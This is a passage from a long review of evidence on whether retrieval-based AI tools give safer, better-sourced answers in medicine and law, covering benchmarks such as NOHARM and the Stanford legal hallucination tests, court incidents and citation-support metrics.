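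The researchers also scored an answer that recommends nothing, and it led to potential severe harm in 37% of cases. Such an answer can cause harm only by omission, so 37% of the cases must contain an action that all three physicians considered dangerous to leave out. A severe omission was impossible in the other 63%. Counting only the cases where one was possible makes the low percentages a little less impressive and the high ones worse. LiSA left out an essential action in at most 8% of the cases that had one (2.9/37). If four-fifths of the worst model's severe cases involved omissions, it left one out in about half of them (24.6 × 0.8 / 37 = 53%).

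News reports often give a different figure for the share of harmful errors that were omissions. Lazarus (2026), in *A new medical AI study found the same flaw*, reported 76.6%, which comes from the 2025 version of the benchmark, when it tested 31 models.

How many omissions a study finds depends heavily on how it defines them. In *IatroBench*, Gringras (2026) had two AI judges score the same medical answers with different marking procedures. Of the 551 answers in which one judge found harm from omission, the other found none in 86.6%. That figure does not apply to NOHARM, because the scenarios in *IatroBench* deliberately set caution against helpfulness, and much of the disagreement concerned answers that withheld advice but referred the person elsewhere. NOHARM's checklist of specific actions leaves less room for this kind of disagreement, but its marker often counts an action as missing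 when the answer only implies it. Many of the omissions also concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor reading the answer might arrange anyway. Excluding whole categories of action, including counselling, did not change the ranking much, so the comparison between systems is more reliable than the absolute rates.

### Does retrieval explain the lead?

No product was tested with its retrieval switched off, so NOHARM cannot separate the effect of the retrieved documents from that of everything else the companies built. *Doximity Outranks Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI Safety* (Phull, 2026) describes Doximity Ask as combining a search over millions of publications and guidelines with medical calculators, structured drug data, a step that breaks complex cases into parts, and corrections from practising physicians that feed into later answers. Phull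 is Doximity's chief medical officer, so his account of how well this works is marketing, but his list of parts is enough to show that the product is more than a language model with a search engine. The products also differ in their underlying models and document collections.

The researchers ran the systems both with no special prompt and with one that asked for a complete consultation in about 200 or 500 words. General models needed this prompt to do their best, whereas many of the clinical tools did better without it. The researchers attribute this to the prompt interfering with detailed instructions that the companies had already written into their products. If so, part of the clinical tools' advantage over an unprompted chatbot comes from having been told what a good consultation includes. The clinical tools still did better than general models given the prompt, so such instructions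 do not explain the whole lead.

Harm also fell when one model revised another's answer or merged several models' answers into one. The result was better than the best single model's when a strong model produced the final answer, but a weak final reviewer could make it worse. Scores were 2.6 percentage points higher on average when a different model reviewed the answer than when the same model reviewed its own, presumably because different models omit different things. If omissions are the main danger, a second model can supply some of the missing information without any new documents.

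Retrieval could still contribute, since a guideline on infusion reactions will probably list the referral and the blood tests. In Kim and colleagues' same-model comparison, relevant passages made answers more complete, but irrelevant ones led models to leave things out. A more recent comparison, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), suggests a small benefit for strong models. It tested a dermatology assistant that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and searches again if the evidence looks insufficient. On questions from existing tests, the assistant raised GPT-5's accuracy from 92.7% to 93.0%, which could be chance. On questions about case reports published after the model's training, accuracy rose from 77.1% to 80.5%. The weakest model, Gemma 3, gained 8.6 points on the first set and 22.7 on the second.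 These results probably overstate retrieval's benefit, because they cover only the questions for which the system rated its evidence as sufficient, less than half of each set.

The clinical tools were also more consistent than general models when the details of a case changed. Retrieval might explain this, since a search on the same problem should return similar documents each time, but the study didn't test that. It also didn't grade citations, so a tool could earn a perfect score with references that don't support its advice.

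### The tested system and the product

NOHARM's main results come from automated connections to the companies' systems, which may not behave exactly like the websites and apps that doctors use. Developers submit such connections for testing through ARISE's *Medical AI Superintelligence Test (MAST) Leaderboard*, the benchmark's public home. When people entered the 100 base cases into several clinical products by hand, the scores were lower than in the automated tests. But the manual tests used the 200-word prompt, which tends to make these tools perform worse, so the drop doesn't prove that doctors get a weaker system.

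One company said that its system was being updated during the manual tests and asked for a repeat, and the researchers published both results. Daniel Nadler, the chief executive of OpenEvidence, told Lazarus that a rigorous study should not let "AIs with perfect memories" ask for re-tests. A system that remembered the cases could have an unfair advantage the second time. The researchers partly addressed concerns about memorisation in the main benchmark, for which they had published 30% of the cases. They built two systems that memorised the public cases, and both did nearly perfectly on those and clearly worse on the private ones. None of the systems in the study showed that pattern.

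The companies have claimed more from the ranking than the data support. AMBOSS says that it came first. Lazarus reported that Doximity did, and Mullie (2026), in *Doximity Outranks OpenEvidence, Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study*, made a similar claim on Doximity's blog. The four products did not differ significantly in severe harm, so a hospital would have little reason to choose between them on these grounds. The products also keep changing. Bruce (2026), in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*, reports that OpenEvidence released three new models in September, one of which answered every question on the MedQA exam correctly. The score shows a great deal of medical knowledge but gives little indication of what the model would leave out of a treatment plan.

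### What physicians did with the advice

The NOHARM team also ran a randomized study with 101 US physicians in general fields such as internal and family medicine. Each physician wrote plans for six cases: two using ordinary internet searches and reference works but no AI, two using an AI assistant, and two using any resource. The assigned assistant was GPT-5.4 in a chat interface, not one of the clinical retrieval tools. The study can show whether AI advice helps physicians, but not whether advice built on retrieval helps them more.

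Physicians with the assistant wrote better plans than physicians with conventional resources, but they still scored below many AI systems working alone. Judging by the chat records, this may be because they made limited use of the assistant. Those who used it sent an average of 1.8 messages per case, and it often suggested appropriate actions that they left out of their plans. Physicians also thought of things that the assistant had missed. If they had added all its suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both their actual plans and GPT-5.4 alone.

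This is under-reliance, the opposite of the danger that citations raise. But adding every suggestion may not be good medicine. The raters judged only medical harm to the patient and ignored cost, so adding several marginal tests barely lowers a plan's score. In *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), Joel Selanikio, a paediatrician who prefers OpenEvidence to general models, says "it would be crazy if I actually followed every recommendation" and calls doing so a huge waste of resources. Physicians in the study may have considered some of the advice they left out and rejected it for reasons that the scoring does not capture.

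When physicians could use any resource, they consulted OpenEvidence in 22.3% of their responses and other external AI chatbots in 19.8%, according to a press release from OpenEvidence (2026). The company presents this as a sign of trust, but physicians may equally have used it out of habit or because it is free. Because they chose their own tools, we can't tell from these figures which tool led to safer plans.

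### Two studies with opposite winners

Other comparisons of the same kinds of systems have produced conflicting results about which is better. In June 2026, Eric Oermann's group at NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York, published a study in which general models beat OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. Its most useful test used 100 questions that clinicians had typed into the hospital's own version of GPT. Twelve physicians scored the answers from 1 to 4 without knowing which system had written them. Gemini, GPT and Claude scored between 3.52 and 3.62, OpenEvidence 3.24 and UpToDate 3.17 (Vishwanath, 2026, *Peer Review File*). Google's AI Overviews scored 3.27.

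These scores combine safety with style. OpenEvidence averaged 2.84 for clarity and, if its overall score is the plain average of the four ratings, about 3.37 across correctness, completeness and safety. No system produced significantly more harmful content or hallucinations than the others. Physicians rated the general models' answers higher, but the study did not show that those models were better at avoiding harm. OpenEvidence has demanded a retraction and alleges an undisclosed conflict of interest, saying that the researchers had earlier sought access to its system for a competing product. Oermann told Spichak that his group stands by the study and disclosed its interests as the rules require.

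*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite. In the study, 149 physicians compared pairs of answers to 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence. The answers came from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's win rate was 25 percentage points higher than its loss rate. GPT-5.5's win rate was 21 points lower than its loss rate, and the other two models won about as often as they lost.

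OpenEvidence ran the survey under a plan agreed with the researchers. It emailed 12,000 physicians, and 1.2% completed the evaluation. OpenEvidence's largest lead, 39 points, was for the quality of its sources, although the physicians in the main analysis saw the answers without their citations. They must have judged the sources from the text, such as a mention of a guideline, and perhaps partly from a general impression that the answer was good.

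All three general models had web search switched on, so Feng and colleagues were comparing one way of finding sources with another. Their result suggests that the choice of documents and the design of the system around them matter, as they did in the earlier tests with narrow collections. It doesn't show how answers with sources compare with answers without them.

In both studies, the type of system that had supplied the questions performed best. Doctors probably ask a chatbot and a medical search engine different things, and each company tunes its product for the questions it receives. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the source of the questions may have favored OpenEvidence, but this doesn't fully explain their result. OpenEvidence still led on accuracy by 14 points on 187 questions from HealthBench, a test developed by OpenAI.

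### Known errors and missing outcomes

Smaller studies of OpenEvidence, the clinical retrieval product that independent researchers have examined most often, have had mixed results. In *Promise or Precaution*, an exploratory study, eleven clinicians in six countries searched for ten common conditions. They rated 88% of the results as completely or almost entirely accurate, but only 73% scored well for comprehensiveness. Searches from the US matched management guidelines better than searches from elsewhere. A doctor in Kenya may therefore be more likely than one in the US to get an answer that reports its source correctly but doesn't fit local practice.

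In *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) examined how urgently OpenEvidence tells people to seek care. It overstated the urgency more often than it understated it. In an earlier test, ChatGPT Health, an assistant for consumers, had underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of true emergencies. The two products serve different users, so comparing them does not test the effect of retrieval either. Excessive caution also has drawbacks when it sends people to emergency departments unnecessarily.

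Drug doses are a more worrying area because a single wrong number can do harm. Adam Rodman, a physician and AI researcher in Boston, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups such as a dose and a general model for difficult cases. UW School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) describes medication errors in OpenEvidence that included a dangerously high dose and misread research. These examples show that a product built on medical literature can make serious errors of commission, but not how often it does. Hughes's *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously* (2026) reports that Doximity's dose-checking tool outperformed general models in a comparison the company published. Because Doximity designed the test and sells the tool, its comparison is a poor substitute for an independent estimate.

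These evaluations all measured what a system or a physician would recommend, and none followed patients. Some of the harmful recommendations would never hurt anyone because a colleague, a pharmacist or the patient would notice the mistake. Marzyeh Ghassemi, who studies medical AI at MIT, told Spichak in July 2026 that there was not enough evidence to claim that any of these systems improves patient outcomes. Rodman doubts that anyone expects a reference work to change outcomes by itself. That is reasonable for a textbook, but a tool that writes a treatment plan for a particular patient does more, and a trial could measure whether those patients fare better.

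## Does retrieval make legal answers more reliable?

In the most detailed independent test so far, legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, made fewer false statements than a model without retrieval. Law seems well suited to retrieval because both companies already hold large databases of court decisions, statutes and commentary, and a model that answers from them should be less likely to invent cases. But 17% to 33% of the tools' answers still contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support them, and many of those answers cited real decisions.

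### Why similar wording is not enough

A court decision binds only some other courts. An American federal appeals court, for example, has to follow the Supreme Court and its own earlier rulings, but not the rulings of a neighbouring region's appeals court. A later decision can overrule an earlier one, and a legislature can rewrite the statute the court interpreted. Even a valid rule from the right court may depend on facts that the client's case lacks.

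A search that ranks passages by similarity of meaning takes little account of whether a passage states current law. An overruled decision and the one that overruled it discuss the same subject in similar words, so they tend to get similar scores. Judges also set out the losing side's arguments before rejecting them, so a passage can clearly state a rule that the court went on to reject.

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested the LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters tools in *Hallucination-Free?* and found that choosing what to search for can itself require legal reasoning. In one question, they asked whether a court should grant an airline's motion to dismiss a lawsuit over a fatal crash. The answer depended on negligence, but one tool retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases.

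A tool can give wrong legal advice even when it accurately reports a real case. In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, the Supreme Court held that states may not place an "undue burden" on abortion before a fetus is viable. In 2022 the Court overruled *Casey* in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*. Federal courts now ask only whether a restriction has a rational basis, which is much easier for a state to show. In a trial run before the main test, Magesh and colleagues asked when the undue burden standard applies. LexisNexis's tool, Lexis+ AI, answered as if *Casey* were still the law and cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*.

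*Reynolds* is a real case, and it does describe the undue burden standard. No court has overturned it, so LexisNexis's service for checking whether a case is still valid gave it a positive symbol. The citation fails only on the last of the three questions from the first section, whether the source fits the reader's circumstances, because the rule that *Reynolds* describes ended when *Casey* was overruled. To find the mistake, a reader has to notice that the answer depends on *Casey* and look up that case. A lawyer who stopped at *Reynolds* could tell a clinic that it has a good federal challenge to a restriction that courts would now probably uphold.

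Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI gave the same outdated answer, but its error is easier to catch. All three articles it cited discuss the reversal, and one has "Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title.

### The 2024 test of Lexis and Westlaw tools

Magesh and colleagues asked three retrieval tools and GPT-4, which answered without retrieval, 202 legal questions. They registered the questions with an outside body before the test to guard against choosing questions based on the results. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam practice, and 70 depended on a particular place or time. Another 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion. The team ran the questions between March and May 2024, and people with legal training marked every answer by hand.

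The researchers classed an answer as incorrect if it contained any false statement, and as misgrounded if it stated the law correctly but cited a source that did not support the statement or did not apply. Their example of misgrounding is a correct statement that the Constitution protects same-sex marriage, with a citation to *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. They counted both incorrect and misgrounded answers as hallucinations. They classed an answer as incomplete if it was a refusal, or if it was correct but lacked citations for its key points.

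| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

The last column is calculated from the others. For Lexis+ AI, it is 17 / (17 + 65) = 21%. GPT-4 hallucinated more often overall than any of the three legal tools. But among complete answers, Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated at about the same rate as GPT-4, according to Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*. Much of that tool's lower overall rate therefore came from not answering.

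On the questions it answered, Lexis+ AI had roughly half GPT-4's hallucination rate. By the break-even rule in the first section, it would reduce harm unless lawyers accepted about twice as large a share of its wrong answers as of GPT-4's. Full answers from the two Thomson Reuters tools were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's, so even a small increase in lawyers' trust could cancel any benefit on those questions. These comparisons are rough because hallucination rates include misgrounded answers, which still give the right law and may harm nobody.

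The comparison with GPT-4 may also overstate the benefit of retrieval. The researchers told GPT-4 to cite cases and not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which probably made it answer questions it would otherwise have treated more cautiously. But Westlaw's tool appeared to run on GPT-4, so comparing those two comes closer to isolating the effect of retrieval than most product comparisons do.

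Few omissions show up in these results because the researchers marked an incomplete answer as correct if everything in it was true. An answer that gave a tenant the right rule but left out the filing deadline could count as correct. In the medical benchmark NOHARM, omissions made up most of the severe errors, so the share of legal answers that would be unsafe to act on may well be higher than the share with a hallucination.

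Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219, which gave Westlaw more room for mistakes. If Lexis+ AI's chance of an error per word stayed the same, giving answers as long as Westlaw's would raise its hallucination rate from 17% to about 26%. By this rough estimate, length accounts for about half of the gap between the two tools' hallucination rates.

### Bad searches and misread cases

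The tools listed the documents they had retrieved, so Magesh and colleagues could compare each wrong answer with its sources. A wrong answer could have more than one cause. With Lexis+ AI, 47% of hallucinations involved a failure to find the best available source, 38% an authority that did not apply, and 28% a reasoning error. With Westlaw, reasoning errors contributed to 61% of hallucinations and poor retrieval to 20%.

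Westlaw's tool often retrieved a useful document and misread it. In a dispute about the online game *Second Life*, the game's company had announced that it would recognise players' rights in what they created. The tool reported this as the court's own position. In a case about a fraudulent loan, it stated that the Supreme Court had counted the return of collateral as a return of part of the money, when the Court had held the opposite. A lawyer would find either mistake by reading the cited case, but not by only checking that the case exists.

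One of Westlaw's safeguards may have made errors harder to find. Westlaw puts a red flag on decisions that are no longer good law on at least one point. In the answers the researchers graded, the tool never cited a flagged case, but it sometimes repeated what such a case said without any citation. For example, one statement about when courts can decide a whole dispute came from a Missouri ruling that the state's supreme court had overruled. The researchers suspect that the software adds citations after writing the text and leaves out the flagged ones. If so, readers see the outdated rule without the citation that would have alerted them to the problem.

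Butler and Butler (2026), in *Legal RAG Bench*, attribute more of the errors to search. They wrote 100 questions on criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria and combined three embedding models with two language models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. With the best embedding model, the system found the right passage for 86% of the questions, and 94% of the answers were correct. With the other two, it found the right passage for 52% or 53% of the questions, and about 75% of the answers were correct. Changing the language model changed the share of correct answers by less than two percentage points.

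Poor retrieval also led to more invention, at least in one model. GPT-5.2 went beyond the retrieved text in 3% of its answers with the best search, compared with 13% and 18% with the other two. Gemini's rate stayed between 4% and 8%.

The authors work for Isaacus, which makes the winning embedding model. They wrote each question so that one passage would answer it, which makes finding that passage unusually important. The experiment cannot support their conclusion that retrieval failures trigger most hallucinations in commercial legal systems, and Westlaw's 2024 errors are evidence against it. Newer models may misread cases less often than GPT-4 did, and if so, search failures would now cause a larger share of the remaining errors. *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), a test with 532 questions on Canadian case law, still found misreading among the causes. Of the claims that the cited documents did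 not support, it attributes 40% to hallucination and misapplied law.

### The vendors' objections

The first version of the Stanford-led study, in May 2024, left out Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and tested only one Thomson Reuters tool, Ask Practical Law AI. That tool draws on practical guides written by the company's lawyers and has no direct access to cases and statutes. A company spokesperson told Law360 that the researchers had used it for work it was not meant to do, which was a fair objection. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) also pointed out that the study quoted a Westlaw executive's claim that retrieval cuts hallucinations to "nearly zero", although he had been talking about the product the researchers had not tested.

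The researchers had asked for access to that product three times, and Thomson Reuters had refused. After the first version of their study appeared, the company gave them access, and they ran the same questions on it. LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates at Double* (2024) reported that the product had the highest hallucination rate of the three tools. LexisNexis (2024) used the original findings to promote its own tool.

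Thomson Reuters replied that its internal tests showed about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it", according to an Artificial Lawyer article reposted by Practice Source. Both figures could be right, because Magesh and colleagues chose difficult questions and say their rates do not estimate how often the tools fail in everyday use. If customers mostly ask for simple lookups, they will see fewer errors. But the tools also did badly on general research questions, and the company has not published the data behind its figure.

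The dispute is partly about what counts as a hallucination. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, which is defensible if it means only that each link leads to a real document. The researchers asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It returned *Luther v. Locke*, a real and obscure decision by a different judge, so the answer contains no hallucination under that narrow definition.

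### What newer tests found

The rates from 2024 describe products that the companies have since changed or replaced. LexisNexis released a second version of Lexis+ AI after the test and then an assistant called Protégé in January 2025. Thomson Reuters launched a new version of its assistant, CoCounsel, in August 2025. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) therefore advises lawyers to read the old results with caution. No one seems to have repeated the test on the new products. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that studies of legal AI appear slowly and measure different tasks, so their results cannot be compared to show a trend.

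In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested Westlaw's and Lexis+ AI's commercial tools for comparing the law of all fifty states, using 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance. The correct answers came from a compilation by lawyers at the US Department of Labor. Westlaw's tool was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI's 64%. An ordinary RAG system from earlier research scored between 66% and 70%.

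The report describes Lexis+ AI's typical error as omission and Westlaw's as commission. Lexis+ AI found only 29% of the laws on the official list. Westlaw's tool found 91% but also reported 596 laws that were not on the list. For example, it said that Alaska can deduct overpaid food assistance from unemployment benefits, and cited unrelated sections of the code. Lexis+ AI left out Alabama, which does have such a law.

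The official list had gaps too. It named ten states where people can keep unemployment benefits while starting a business, or whose laws allow for such a scheme, and the researchers found five more. They corrected for such gaps only when scoring STARA, a tool that some of them had helped develop, and its accuracy rose from 83% to 92%. So some of Westlaw's 596 apparent errors were probably correct answers. Judging by STARA's figures, roughly 140 of the laws it found were missing from the list. If Westlaw had found all of these as well, its accuracy would have risen by about eight points, to 66%. Westlaw also accepted only 300 characters of input, so the researchers had to cut the background that the other systems received.

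The study did not run the same models without retrieval, so it cannot establish whether retrieval helped. But the scores show that access to every state's statutes is not enough for a reliable survey. STARA, which keeps each provision together with its definitions and cross-references, did much better on the same questions.

Results look better on questions from ordinary legal practice. For Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), law firms supplied 200 research questions with reference answers, and lawyers and librarians graded the responses without knowing their source. Three legal research products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) averaged 80% for accuracy. ChatGPT also scored 80%, and a group of lawyers without generative AI scored 71%, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025).

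These percentages are averages of marks from 0 to 3, so an answer could lose marks without being wrong. The lawyers, who averaged 71%, often gave short, correct answers that lacked details in the model answer. They also received fewer zeros than the AI products, and a zero meant the answer was substantively wrong or missing. One seriously wrong answer may matter more to a client than several slightly incomplete ones, so the lawyers may have been safer despite their lower average.

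ChatGPT searched the web by default, so this compares types of retrieval. The legal products scored 76% for the quality of their sources and ChatGPT scored 70%. ChatGPT did better on questions that needed the latest information, because legal products often search only their own databases. These databases keep out bad sources but can also lack recent changes in the law.

Each question helped the systems by specifying where to search, for instance in California's statutes, which a real client would not know. Vendors could withdraw before publication, as vLex did with its tool, Vincent AI. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part. The scores therefore do not cover the best-known products and may favour companies that expected to do well. Thomson Reuters has developed its own test instead. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) describes experienced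 attorneys reviewing CoCounsel's performance on 50 complex tasks. Alexander is the company's vice president for the reliability of CoCounsel, so the review cannot replace an outside evaluation.

### A randomized trial with law students

Benchmarks score a tool's answer, but lawyers usually edit what the tool gives them. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2025) reports the first randomized trial of a retrieval-based legal tool used by people with legal training. According to Michigan Law (2025), 127 students at two American law schools each completed six assignments, such as writing a legal memo or an email to a client. They did two with Vincent AI, the retrieval-based tool, two with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, and two without AI.

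Both tools improved the quality of the work. They raised productivity significantly in five of the six assignments, by between 50% and 130%. The reasoning model improved the depth of the students' analysis. Vincent AI did not add hallucinations to the work, which the researchers saw as its particular advantage. They suggest combining retrieval with a reasoning model could help more than either alone.

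vLex's *Ready for Primetime* (2025) announced that the company's Vincent AI hallucinated less than o1-preview and even less than the students. The researchers' more cautious summary says only that the tool avoids introducing more hallucinations.

The trial is the best evidence here that a retrieval tool can help people do legal work without making it less reliable. But it does not isolate the effect of retrieval, because the two tools differed in much more than their access to documents. The participants were also advanced law students who could recognise a doubtful citation, so someone with no legal training might get very different results from the same tool.

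### Errors that reached a court

In April 2026 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, traced false statements in two briefs to Westlaw's CoCounsel, a professional research product. The defendant in *United States v. Farris* had pleaded guilty to drug charges and was appealing against a longer sentence for having played a leading role. His court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, had a staff member upload the case documents to CoCounsel, which wrote a first draft that Howe then worked on for six hours. He used the same process for the reply brief.

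Every authority at issue was real, but three quotations did not appear in the sources the brief named. The brief also described a similar sentence increase in *United States v. Washington* as reversed, when the court had upheld it. Howe admitted that the AI had produced the false quotations and that he had not checked the draft properly. The judges refused to pay him for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred him for possible discipline. They also cited Magesh and colleagues to warn that tools from trusted legal companies can produce inaccuracies.

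Being able to check citations protects a client only if the lawyer does it. Howe had the training and the subscription to check every one. He bore part of the penalty, but his client, who could not afford a lawyer, had to wait for a new one to start the appeal again.

Most incidents that courts have reported involve general chatbots. Afane and colleagues count more than 400 cases worldwide with AI-fabricated citations or statutes and say these came largely from consumer products. The larger and more recent count in the first section does not separate the types of tool. Retrieval probably explains part of the difference, since a tool that links to a database can take its citations from there instead of inventing them. The record may also understate the failures of professional tools, because anyone can look up whether a case exists, but finding a false description of a real case requires reading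 it. In *Farris*, the judges first became suspicious because of the brief's file name, "CoCounsel Skill Results".

Lawyers catch some of these errors. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that the Westlaw and Lexis assistants often cite cases that do not support the stated principle. The defender gave the example of asking whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The answer sounded reasonable and cited a case, and the defender discovered only by reading the case that it did not say what the assistant claimed.

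Checking a legal AI tool's answers takes time, which reduces the benefit of using it. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024) reports that the large law firm Paul Weiss tested one product for nearly a year and a half without developing hard measures of the time saved, because reviewing the output was so laborious.

### People without a lawyer

Someone without a lawyer is less likely to have a subscription to a legal database or to know to check whether a case was later reversed. They may also have no reason to doubt an answer from a government website. New York City's MyCity chatbot answered business owners' questions using the city's official pages. In March 2024, the news outlet The Markup reported that the chatbot had told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips and landlords that they could refuse tenants with housing vouchers. Both are illegal in the city.

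In cases like these, the harm can also fall on people who never saw the answer. A waiter who loses tips, or a family that a landlord turns away, has no citation to check. The business owner may also face a penalty, even after asking an official source in good faith. Courts may sometimes make a chatbot's operator pay, but that helps only people who discover the mistake and bring a claim. Magesh and colleagues mention a Canadian airline that was liable for negligent misrepresentation because of what its chatbot had said.

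People without legal training are also more likely to ask questions that rest on a misunderstanding. In the 2024 test, Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's tool and GPT-4 often corrected false premises, while Ask Practical Law AI mostly declined to answer. But the test had only 22 such questions, and the tools could still repeat a user's mistake. In an earlier trial question, Ask Practical Law AI accepted that Justice Ginsburg had dissented from the Supreme Court's same-sex marriage decision, when she had joined the majority, and attributed the supposed dissent to her views on international copyright.

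*Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (2026) points out that researchers have mostly tested legal tools with professionals in mind. Some of its own questions are written from the perspective of ordinary users, but it measures what a system tells them, not whether they notice its errors. Many people are already using AI in court. In November 2026, Stanford HAI highlighted research on lawsuits in two Californian counties by Daniel Ho, who co-wrote the 2024 test. More than a third of the civil suits filed there this year, excluding debt collection, showed signs of AI use. Those signs do not show whether the tool used retrieval or whether the filing was wrong. Some of these people would otherwise have had no legal help, so even an imperfect tool could leave them better off, unless its mistake makes them miss a deadline or lose a valid claim.

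## Do the cited sources support what the answer says?

The cited sources often support only part of the answer. Retrieval has made citations to nonexistent sources much rarer. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) examined all 4,979 citations that OpenEvidence gave in response to 150 prompts and confirmed none as fabricated. Small models can still invent references, as Llama did in Kim and colleagues' test. Lotan and colleagues did not check whether the references support the tool's claims. Researchers who have checked this in other systems report that between 4% and more than half of cited claims lack support. Much of that range comes from differences in how they checked.

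### Citation precision and citation recall

To measure support, researchers split an answer into claims, open the source behind each one, and judge whether it supports the claim fully, partly or not at all. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined two scores based on these judgements:

citation recall = statements that their citations fully support / all statements about the world

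citation precision = citations that support their statement / all citations

A statement without a citation lowers recall, even if it is common knowledge. A citation that supports only part of a statement counts towards precision only if the statement's citations together support all of it and none does so alone. These scores differ from NOHARM's precision and recall, which count medical recommendations instead of citations.

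The following answer to a parent whose daughter has bumped her head is invented. It cites three web pages, A, B and C.

| Sentence | Support from each cited page | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most bumps to a child's head are minor. | A: full; B: full | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| See a doctor if she vomits repeatedly or is hard to wake. | A: partial (vomiting); C: partial (hard to wake) | Yes, together | 2 of 2 |
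| Keep her awake after the injury. | B: none | No | 0 of 1 |
| Symptoms can appear a day or two later. | No citation | No | None |
| Hold a cold pack on the bump for 20 minutes. | C: partial (gives no time) | No | 0 of 1 |

Recall is 2/5 = 40% and precision is 4/6 = 67%. A system could raise its recall by citing every page it found after every sentence, but that would lower its precision.

In early 2023, Liu and colleagues had 34 people score answers from four AI search engines, using 1,450 queries on general topics. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences in the answers (recall), and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to (precision). The raters also scored how useful each answer seemed before they opened its sources. Bing Chat had the highest precision (89.5%) and the lowest usefulness rating, while YouChat had the lowest precision (63.6%) and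 the highest usefulness rating. Across the four engines, the correlation between precision and usefulness was −0.96.

That figure is less conclusive than it seems because it can be reproduced from the averages of the four search engines, so it rests on four data points. The usefulness ratings also ranged only from 4.34 to 4.62 out of 5. The researchers' explanation is still plausible. Bing Chat tended to copy its sources closely, which makes a citation accurate even when the sentence is irrelevant. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied statements about biological evolution.

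### SourceCheckup's results for medical answers

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) automated this kind of check for medicine in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*. Their system, SourceCheckup, writes medical questions, collects a model's answers and sources, splits each answer into statements, and uses a language model to compare the statements with the sources.

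Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024) describes an earlier version of the study. The questions came from the Mayo Clinic's pages for patients, the doctors' reference work UpToDate, and r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where people ask doctors medical questions. Physicians reviewed hundreds of statements and sources, and the automated checker, GPT-4, agreed with their consensus more often than the physicians agreed with each other. This is reassuring, though the comparison slightly favours the checker, because a consensus smooths out individual mistakes and is therefore easier to agree with than a single physician.

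The published version covers seven models, 800 questions and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers contained at least one statement that the sources did not fully support. GPT-4o with web search was at the better end of this range, but about 30% of its statements lacked support, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement.

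Those two figures suggest that unsupported statements are concentrated in certain answers. If each statement independently had a 30% chance of lacking support, only 12% of six-statement answers (0.7^6) would be fully supported, but about half of GPT-4o's answers were. If its answers were all about the same length, roughly 60% of the statements in the other half lacked support. A reader who finds one unsupported statement therefore has good reason to doubt the answer's other citations.

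The earlier version, which tested five models on 1,200 questions, shows more clearly what web search changed. Four of the models frequently gave links that did not work, and one of them, Gemini Pro, produced fully supported answers only about 10% of the time. GPT-4 with web search did not give dead links, but up to 30% of its statements were still unsupported. Retrieval therefore removed an error that readers could catch by clicking a link, but they would still have to read the sources to find the unsupported statements. In one case, GPT-4 cited a paper to support the statement that the diagnostic criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to everyone, but the paper's conclusion was the opposite.

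Answers to questions based on the Reddit forum had the weakest support. Even with web search, GPT-4 fully supported only 30% of them. Stanford HAI infers that the models do worst for the patients who may need them most. But forum questions often have no clear answer and draw on several fields of medicine, so a web page that supports the whole answer may not exist. Low support therefore doesn't necessarily mean the advice was worse.

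### Google's AI Overviews in September 2026

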